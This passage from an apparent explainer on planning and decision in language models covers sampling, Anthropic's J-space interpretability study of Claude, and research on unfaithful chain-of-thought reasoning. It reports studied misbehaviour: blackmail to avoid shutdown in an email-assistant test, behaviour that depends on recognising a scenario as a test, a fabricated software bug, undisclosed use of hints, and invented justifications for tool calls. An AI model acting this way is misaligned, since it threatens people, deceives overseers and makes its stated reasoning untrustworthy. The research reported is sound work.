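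The comparison favours the model less in other respects. The cook decided to toss a coin and accept the result, and she could still change her mind if it disappointed her, whereas the people who run the model set up its sampling. The cook also tosses once, while the model draws at every token. A closer comparison would be a cook who draws lots for each ingredient, with the odds weighted by what is already in her basket. Once she has the fish, lemons become very likely, and she may well end up with a good dinner.

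Whether that cook has a plan depends on where the weights come from. If she has a particular dinner in mind and it makes her more likely to choose lemons, she is following a plan, though chance affects how she carries it out. If the weights reflect only which foods usually go together, she is improvising. Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet is closer to the first case. Changing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, so the model's representation of the ending had been affecting the odds of the words before it.

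Psychologists also use chance to describe human choices. In a model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a value for the person, random noise raises or lowers that value on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. Using Gumbel noise instead gives the softmax probabilities, which also follow from Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice. Ravfogel and colleagues adopt the Gumbel-max method partly because it has the same form as Thurstone's model. If this kind of noise ruled out decisions, many human choices that these theories describe well would not count as decisions either.

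A defender of Keshet could answer that the noise in these theories partly stands in for what the psychologist doesn't know. A diner who orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday may have had a reason each time, whereas the noise in a language model comes from outside and has no connection with any reason. That difference is real, but it can't be what prevents a model from deciding. If the table of noise is filled in beforehand, nothing random happens while the model writes, and each text has the same probability as before. It would be strange if drawing the random numbers earlier gave the model the ability to decide.

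The objection has to rest on what the network does before each draw. Keshet's account allows for this, because it ties authorship to reasons and ownership rather than chance. On that view, a model under greedy decoding would lack authorship just as much as one that samples. This may be right, but the claim needs an argument about reasons and ownership, not about the randomness of the output.

### What holds of one run

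Some statements about a model describe its next-token distribution, and others describe a single run. "The model favours 'rabbit' over 'habit'" describes the distribution after a given text. "The model was heading for 'rabbit'" describes one run from some point onwards. In the invented example, this second statement becomes a reasonable description after "like", although 40% of all runs end in "habit".

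Counting the endings of many runs can't show when each ending was settled. A 60/40 split could arise because an early word nearly determines the ending, or because the ending stays open until the last word. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to keep the opening fixed and resample the rest. If nearly all lines that begin "His hunger was like" end in "rabbit", the ending was settled early in those runs. Guessing games give the opposite result, because regenerating the chatbot's final reveal can produce a different object even when the whole conversation before it is fixed.

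Two runs of the same prompt can follow different plans, so variation between runs doesn't prove that no run contains a plan, as sceptics sometimes claim. It is also a mistake to treat a plan in one run as the model's settled view. A story that builds carefully towards a reconciliation shows that this run was following a plan, but it is only weak evidence of how the next run will end.

The variation matters much more when the answers can't all be acceptable. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for a safety violation. In 60 runs out of 100 it advises her to report him, in the other 40 it advises against it, and every reply gives fluent reasons and sounds certain. She sees only one of these replies. It may follow a consistent line of argument, but it would be wrong to say that the model had reached a judgement on her question, because a different random draw near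 the start could have led it to argue the other side.

A model that gives opposite advice when the same prompt is repeated has no settled opinion on that question. The same would be true of a person who gave opposite advice each time she was asked, with no memory of the previous occasion and no new information, however well she argued. The objection is therefore right about the stability of a judgement, but it has to be applied question by question, because a model can give varying answers to one question and the same answer to another in every run.

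Greedy decoding would give the employee the same advice every time, but a small change in how she worded her question might still reverse it. She would learn more by asking the question several times in separate conversations, at the usual temperature, and counting how often each answer came up.

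## Unspoken concepts inside Claude

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anyone who claims that there is no thought behind the text has to explain this intermediate step. The Dallas example showed one such step, in which a representation of Texas led Claude to "Austin". In July 2026 Anthropic published a much broader study of unspoken steps, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

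People can put a plan for dinner into words but not the brain activity that keeps them upright. Global workspace theory, an influential account in neuroscience, explains this difference by proposing that many specialised parts of the brain work separately but share a "workspace". Information that enters the workspace can be used by all of them, which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers therefore looked for representations that Claude could put into words, then tested whether these also served the other functions of a workspace.

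### The Jacobian lens

At each position in a text, the network has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. If a researcher slightly changes this vector at one layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the top layer's vector at the same position. Through attention, it also alters the top layer's vectors at later positions, so the change affects both the next token and later ones.

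For a very small change, the effect is proportional to the change. A table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix then describes it completely, because each entry gives the effect of one number in the lower vector on one number in the top vector. The researchers computed these matrices for a thousand passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

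Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the top layer's vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over $t$, $t'$ and all the passages.

The network already has a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the top layer's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token, and each row is a direction in the activations at layer $\ell$. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes Claude more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. To read a vector $h$, the researchers compute

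$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where "norm" is a rescaling that the network also applies before it scores tokens. The result is a ranked list of words.

The average matters because a representation's effect in a single prompt depends on both its meaning and the context. In the question about legs, strengthening the representation of a spider raises the probability of "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would connect the representation with "8". In a story about a cellar, the same representation might lead to "web" or "scream". Across a thousand passages these effects mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider". The lens therefore identifies words Claude could say if the occasion arose, which need not be the words it is about to say.

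An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It does this better than the Jacobian lens, so it tends to skip the steps in between. On one prompt, it gave the answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". (The study numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth.) The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network and shows only the next token in the last few layers, so the researchers focus on layers 38 to 92.

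About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once in that range. J-space is the researchers' name for whatever the network can represent by combining a small number of them. J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it.

### Counting to five

Given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", Sonnet 4.5 counted to five and wrote nothing about introspection. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply. Until the last few layers, it also ranked "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top.

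"Halfway" and "done" are the more interesting words because they track how far the count has got. "Consciousness" may be there only because the prompt contains "introspect", since the lens often picks up such associations. When Claude had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that Claude is using it, and the researchers relied on interventions for most of their claims.

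### Reporting a silent choice

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Claude then answered "Rugby".

This success is expected, since the lens finds its directions by their effect on what Claude writes. A more informative test used a second representation of each item, made without the lens. The researchers recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" that item and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and rescaled both to the same strength. The J-space part held only 6 or 7% of the variance, yet swapping it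 put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. That 5% fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. So most of what Claude represents about rugby does not help it say that rugby was the sport it had thought of.

The researchers also told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading the question, Claude reported lightning. It also correctly named most of the hundred concepts they tried. Claude wrote "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it named the thought, so the direction was not simply pushing it to write the word.

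The sport experiment resembles the guessing games, in which models usually had no settled secret, but the researchers read the activations only just before the answer. In another of the study's tests, seven prompts told Claude to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item Claude eventually named was already at or near the top of the lens's ranking while Claude was reading the user's message. This suggests that a preference can exist before the reply begins, but it is weak evidence that Claude had committed to an item. The researchers counted the best rank anywhere in the message, so an obvious favourite such as soccer would rank high even if Claude had settled on nothing. They also did not alter the early representation to see whether the later answer would change.

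### Holding something in mind on request

To test whether Claude can control these representations, the researchers had it copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", along with "fruit", "imagery" and "thinking". When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

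The answer to a sum like this reached the lens's top five words in 95% of trials. When Claude also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits, the figure fell to 72%. The concept and the answer seemed to alternate, with one appearing at one token of the copied sentence and the other at another.

Part of this is not control, because merely mentioning a concept or a sum in the prompt made it appear in the lens on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. The concept appeared about as often when Claude was told not to think about it as when it was merely mentioned. It appeared much less often when it was described as irrelevant to the task. That difference is better evidence of control than the citrus fruits are, because all these prompts name the concept and only the wording around it changes.

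The instructions also affected the J-space much more than the rest of the network. In one test, Claude read some JavaScript with an instruction to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but with its J-space part removed, a probe that could tell real Python from other code hardly moved. In this and three similar tests, instructions to imagine a property shifted such probes by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted them by three to six. Claude seems to have represented the idea of Python without mistaking the code for Python.

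### Steps on the way to an answer

In the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that depend on one unspoken step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

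Swaps of the unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that Claude uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

The J-space again had a much larger effect than its size would suggest. The researchers built representations of the unspoken steps without the lens, using prompts that hinted at the same step in different ways. The J-space part of these representations explained 10 to 15% of their variance but changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. The rest changed the answer in 28%, but in 6% when the researchers held the J-space directions for that concept fixed. The rest therefore seems to affect answers mostly through the J-space.

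Arithmetic gives the clearest view of several steps in a row. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model needs 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, these numbers reached the top of the lens in that order, at later and later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced individual steps. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so Claude was carrying out the remaining operations on it. If the "63" direction had only pushed Claude towards an associated answer, the two results should have been similar.

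Not every step went through the J-space. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and their sum, 21, was already computed when it appeared in the lens. The researchers conclude that the network does the first addition elsewhere and passes on the result.

The same method also found a small case of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is backward planning because it fits the earlier word to the new ending. But the planning extends over only one word. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so this experiment, unlike the one with "rabbit", doesn't show that Claude used a plan stored at the line break.

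### One edit and several questions

Researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, using the same edit each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This suggests that Claude uses the same representation of France for all three questions. If it had a separate one for each, an edit that changed its answer about the capital would have left its answer about the language alone.

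The swaps did not always work. The full test used countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. The answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers never did. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was weak in the lens before the edit. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Either way, the results support a shared representation of countries much better than they support shared representations of concepts in general.

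### Information that Claude uses without being able to say it

Claude can't report every representation that affects what it writes. Researchers showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it read the instruction that followed. When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

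The edit did not change the passage, so Claude could still have picked up the language from the Spanish words when it continued the text. It could have done the same when it named the language, but its answer matched the edit. Claude must have obtained the information differently in the two tasks.

When Claude continues text with lines of roughly equal length, it can break its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46, or 65 with the same swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" with the swap. Eleven passages showed the same pattern.

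So Claude had the count in both cases, but brought it into the J-space only when it had to report the count or do something new with it. This is somewhat like a person who stops at the kerb without noticing it, but could have described it if asked.

### Suppressing the unspoken words

The researchers next removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, whatever they were. They left in the directions for words Claude was likely to write next, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than simply stop it from writing. They varied how many layers this covered.

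| Little affected, even by the strongest suppression | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 without suppression |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions with an unspoken step |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | General-knowledge questions without options |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
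| | Writing sonnets |

The strongest suppression brought Claude's accuracy close to zero on questions with an unspoken step, which it normally answers almost perfectly. Ordinary text prediction changed much less. When predictions did go wrong, the text stayed fluent but missed something Claude would have had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

Claude's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think this is because the written steps replace ones it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

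Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the lost ones as flexible, but the division is not always obvious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, yet general-knowledge questions without answer options are among the worst affected. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as not depending on the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks survive would be true by definition. The contrast between tasks that need the same fact, such as the language of the passage or the length of the lines, is stronger evidence.

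Removing the directions for a few chosen words can also change a decision. In a test scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "simulation" and other words about tests. The model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Its representation of the scenario as staged was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

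### In what sense these are thoughts

A "thought" here means an unspoken concept that Claude uses in reasoning and can report. "Spider" counts, because Claude's answer depends on it and related experiments show that Claude can put such concepts into words. Claude's internal representation of line length does not count while Claude is only breaking lines, even though it encodes a specific length and affects the text.

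Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude reasons with the same representations it reports from. If it didn't, its reports would be poor evidence of how it reaches its answers. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections if someone interrupted its work and asked for them, then tested it without interrupting. In one test, an earlier part of the conversation had Claude fabricate a software bug, and Claude then had to summarise its progress. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing 176 directions for words to do with ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference in the untrained version. So training Claude's answers to interruptions also changed its behaviour without them, and in this test the change depended largely on representations of unspoken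 words. In a second test of deception, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

Jahrens and Martinetz would still deny that "spider" is a thought, because the model's weights and the text determine it. But by that standard, a person who always thinks of a spider when she hears this question isn't having a thought either.

Keshet's objection is harder to answer, because an experiment that swaps one representation for another cannot show whether either means anything to a subject. Whether the state also counts as a belief depends on which philosophical account of belief one accepts.

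The study separates these questions from the question of whether Claude has experiences. It uses the term "access consciousness" for information that is available for speech and reasoning, and takes no position on whether there is anything it is like to be Claude. When researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general, so the change in its descriptions of itself is not evidence that it had been describing real feelings. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the results shows whether Claude feels anything.

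### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the email scenario, "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black". The researchers built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, using passages that lead up to each word. This lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word. The researchers also used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this lens is more likely than the first to skip ahead to the answer.

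A deeper limitation is that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. If it showed "dog", "man" and "bite", nobody could tell which had bitten which. Most of what people call thoughts, including beliefs and plans, depends on such relations. Claude may well represent them somewhere, since it can answer questions about who did what, but the study gives much less evidence of whole unspoken thoughts than of unspoken concepts. The steps in the arithmetic problem come closest to whole thoughts, because each number has a definite role in the calculation.

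The lens can also make Claude appear to have more thoughts than it does. When Claude read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them soon appeared in the lens, including those Claude had not yet reached. Claude was probably representing the category through its members. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across all the layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and they regard the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever workspace the network has.

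Outsiders can test the method on other models, because Anthropic has released code for it and a website, Neuronpedia, offers readings from open models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems. Another is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. It includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, which makes it less likely that those findings are peculiar to Claude. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account of the experiments on Claude itself.

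### The comparison with the brain

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the study, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They hold that being conscious of something simply is having that information in the workspace, so they see no reason in principle why a machine could not be conscious. They look for global availability, which means the system can select information and use it flexibly, and self-monitoring, which means it can gather information about itself and reason with it. In their view, the J-space has the first property, and there are preliminary signs of the second.

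Someone who does not share their theory can accept these findings without accepting that they are about consciousness. The theory's creators also have a stake in a result that supports it, and they wrote their commentary while exchanging questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the study's leaders. Even so, they list several ways Claude may differ from a brain.

The first is ignition, in which brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself when a faint image becomes just strong enough for a person to see, instead of growing in proportion to the image's strength. Dehaene and Naccache found no proof of ignition in the first version of the study, and they proposed testing Claude with signals of gradually increasing strength. Gurnee and colleagues later did something similar with text, replacing the country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" with a mixture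 of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, they settled close to one country or the other, and a small change in the mixture could switch which one. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache still say ignition has not been fully demonstrated. They want to see contents compete for limited room, and it remains unclear whether Claude's limits are like a person's.

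The J-space also seemed too large at first, since about 25 directions can be active in it, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea. The experiments with lists of words support this, since only a few unrelated words were present at once. The theory also predicts that the brain's workspace uses special neurons with long connections, whereas Claude's J-space shares its units with everything else the network represents. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could have conscious processing.

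They see other differences as reasons to be cautious about comparing Claude with a human mind. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and its sense of self is unlike a person's. (Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space exists before post-training but takes on the assistant's point of view only after it.) Claude also lacks the loops that keep a human thought going. In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so activity can continue without new input, even when a person is resting. Claude's activations pass through the layers once for each token, and there is no activity between conversations.

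The layers can make up for some of this, as when 21, 42 and 49 appear one after another within a single pass. Attention also helps, because later tokens can draw on representations from earlier ones, so Claude has less need than a person to keep a thought active. But the number of layers still limits how many steps Claude can take in sequence before it has to write something down.

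## Written reasoning and answers settled in advance

A model that writes out its reasoning can state a plan and then follow it. *Thought Anchors* traces an example in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first working toward an answer of 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary. Over the next sentences, it set up a formula, calculated 419,430 and counted 19 binary digits. It then noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found the mistake. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the 20 had wrongly included the zero at the front.

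The thirteenth sentence is a written plan. Later positions can attend to it, so it constrains what the model writes next. After a sentence that proposes converting to decimal, the model is likely to begin that conversion rather than try a different method.

To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, the researchers cut the text just before it, had the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They compared the final answers $A$ with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence:

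$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(A \mid S \text{ kept})\big)$$

The quantity on the right is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ more. In the binary problem, the chance of a correct answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth and rose sharply at the thirteenth. Across 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, sentences in which the model planned or backtracked mattered more than those in which it calculated. Many calculations follow from a plan the model has already written, so it tends to produce them again after a researcher removes them.

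### Constant time per token

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati distinguishes principled reasoning from faked reasoning, in which a model gets correct answers from memory and pattern finding. *What's the plan?* quotes a related argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

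The argument relies on some problems needing more steps than others. Seating fifty wedding guests so that no enemies share a table generally takes a longer search than seating five. But whatever the question, a network's number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can take without writing any down. If the network has to answer in the next token whether a seating plan for fifty exists, and the search needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, it must be recalling or guessing the answer.

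A model that answers in a single token is limited to one pass through its layers to produce that answer. When it writes out its working, each new token goes through all the layers again. A thousand tokens allow a thousand passes, each building on the last, so the model can do more computation for harder problems. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested models on chains of rules designed so that no surface feature pointed to the answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% when it answered at once, the score expected from guessing, and 51.1% when it reasoned in writing first.

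Kambhampati could reply that a model can also produce the written steps from memory. The extra time makes principled reasoning possible but doesn't show that it happens. His argument also limits the size of hidden plans, which have to fit into the model's layers, but it doesn't exclude small ones. *What's the plan?* points out that finding a rhyme needs only limited planning, and that people plan what they are about to say despite their own limits.

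The reply about extra computation assumes that the model uses the steps it writes, which isn't always true.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models often chose the favoured answer and wrote reasoning that justified it on other grounds, without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave newer models, trained to reason at length, test questions with hints about the answer, and checked whether models that used a hint said so. According to the summary in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), they did so in less than 20% of samples.

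Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by five and round down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five. According to the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by five. Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer, but wrote its steps as if it had calculated the cosine first.

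*What's the plan?* interprets the hint experiments in general as hidden planning. On this view, the model must already be considering the suggested answer when it starts to write, and it then chooses its steps to reach that answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found signs of a more gradual process. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the same model the opening sentences of that reasoning, and had it finish 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, usually without a jump at any one sentence. With a hint in the prompt,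 the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

The hint therefore seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step. A model could reach the professor's answer this way without settling on it at the start. But the experiment doesn't rule out an early decision, because a representation of "(B)" could have biased each choice. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at the model's activations from before the reasoning begins.

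### Decisions before the first written step

Cox and colleagues studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and trained probes on the activations at the end of "Let's think step by step:", just before the written reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probes scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social conduct and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

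The researchers then steered the models along the direction the probes had found. This flipped answers more often than steering equally strongly in random directions, and the written reasoning often changed to match. When steered towards "plausible" on a sentence about Lionel Messi, a model wrote that he is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

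Because the steering continued through the final answer, it may have flipped some answers by acting directly on the answer word. That can't fully explain the claim about Messi, which came before the answer and supported it. But the early answers could still change. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading argument for the opposite answer. Steering also had little success in the one model they tried that was trained specifically for long reasoning.

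Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two models with such training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets. But some requests came with no suitable tool, so the prompt alone may have made many decisions easy to predict.

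Steering provides better evidence. At its strongest, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction, while steering along an unrelated true/false direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified cases from one test set in which steering had made this model call a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those the model had invented facts or wishes to justify the call. Because the steering continued while the model reasoned, these results show that it can rationalise a decision imposed on it, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

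*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a conflicting result for a model that could act or abstain. During the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end they scored 0.976. The researchers warn that by then the activations may contain information copied from the written explanation, so a probe that agrees with the explanation doesn't show that the model had that reason beforehand.

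### The point at which the answer settles

How early an answer settles may depend on how much the question needs reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on general-knowledge questions and graduate-level science questions. At intervals through the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer and also made the model answer immediately. A separate model judged from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On the general-knowledge questions, which were easier, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the separate model could tell that the reasoning had reached an answer.

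The researchers also compared how quickly the probe and the separate model improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the activations. The difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has settled. But sudden realisations and changes of mind appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably, so they were usually not just a writing habit.

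In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then stayed high even while the model appeared to be checking its work. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump in gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

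They also altered numbers in this model's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after the boundary. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the first condition they also removed everything after the boundary, including any text in which the model might have caught the errors.

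| Study | Decision | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Yes/no answers | Before the reasoning, less reliably in logic |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Before the reasoning |
| *Why2Speak* | Whether to act or abstain | At the end |
| Boppana and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | Early on easy questions, gradually on hard ones |
| Scalena and colleagues | Answers that need reasoning | After 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b |

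Boppana and colleagues think difficulty matters most, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Some of the disagreement comes from their samples, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, the ones most likely to produce performative text.

A probe that identifies the final answer just before the model writes it may also be detecting the next word rather than a decision. In their rule puzzles, Han and colleagues looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe for the name about to appear was correct 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe for the model's final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. However, Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on general-knowledge questions with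 a different kind of probe, and the researchers could not identify the reason. The problem is less serious for probes placed before the reasoning, where the answer is still many words away.

### Stated plans and stated motives

Removing sentences one at a time tests more directly whether the model uses what it writes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that only a small share of written steps affected the answer. These steps were scattered among the others, which fits poorly with the idea that there is a single point after which no step matters. A sentence can also be important without being necessary. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could often recover the right answer from the remaining steps after the researchers altered an important one.

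Macar and colleagues dealt with this redundancy by resampling a sentence repeatedly until its content stopped reappearing. They studied four open models in the scenario where an email assistant can blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down, starting from 20 pieces of reasoning per model that had led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four replacements, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose his affair, were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

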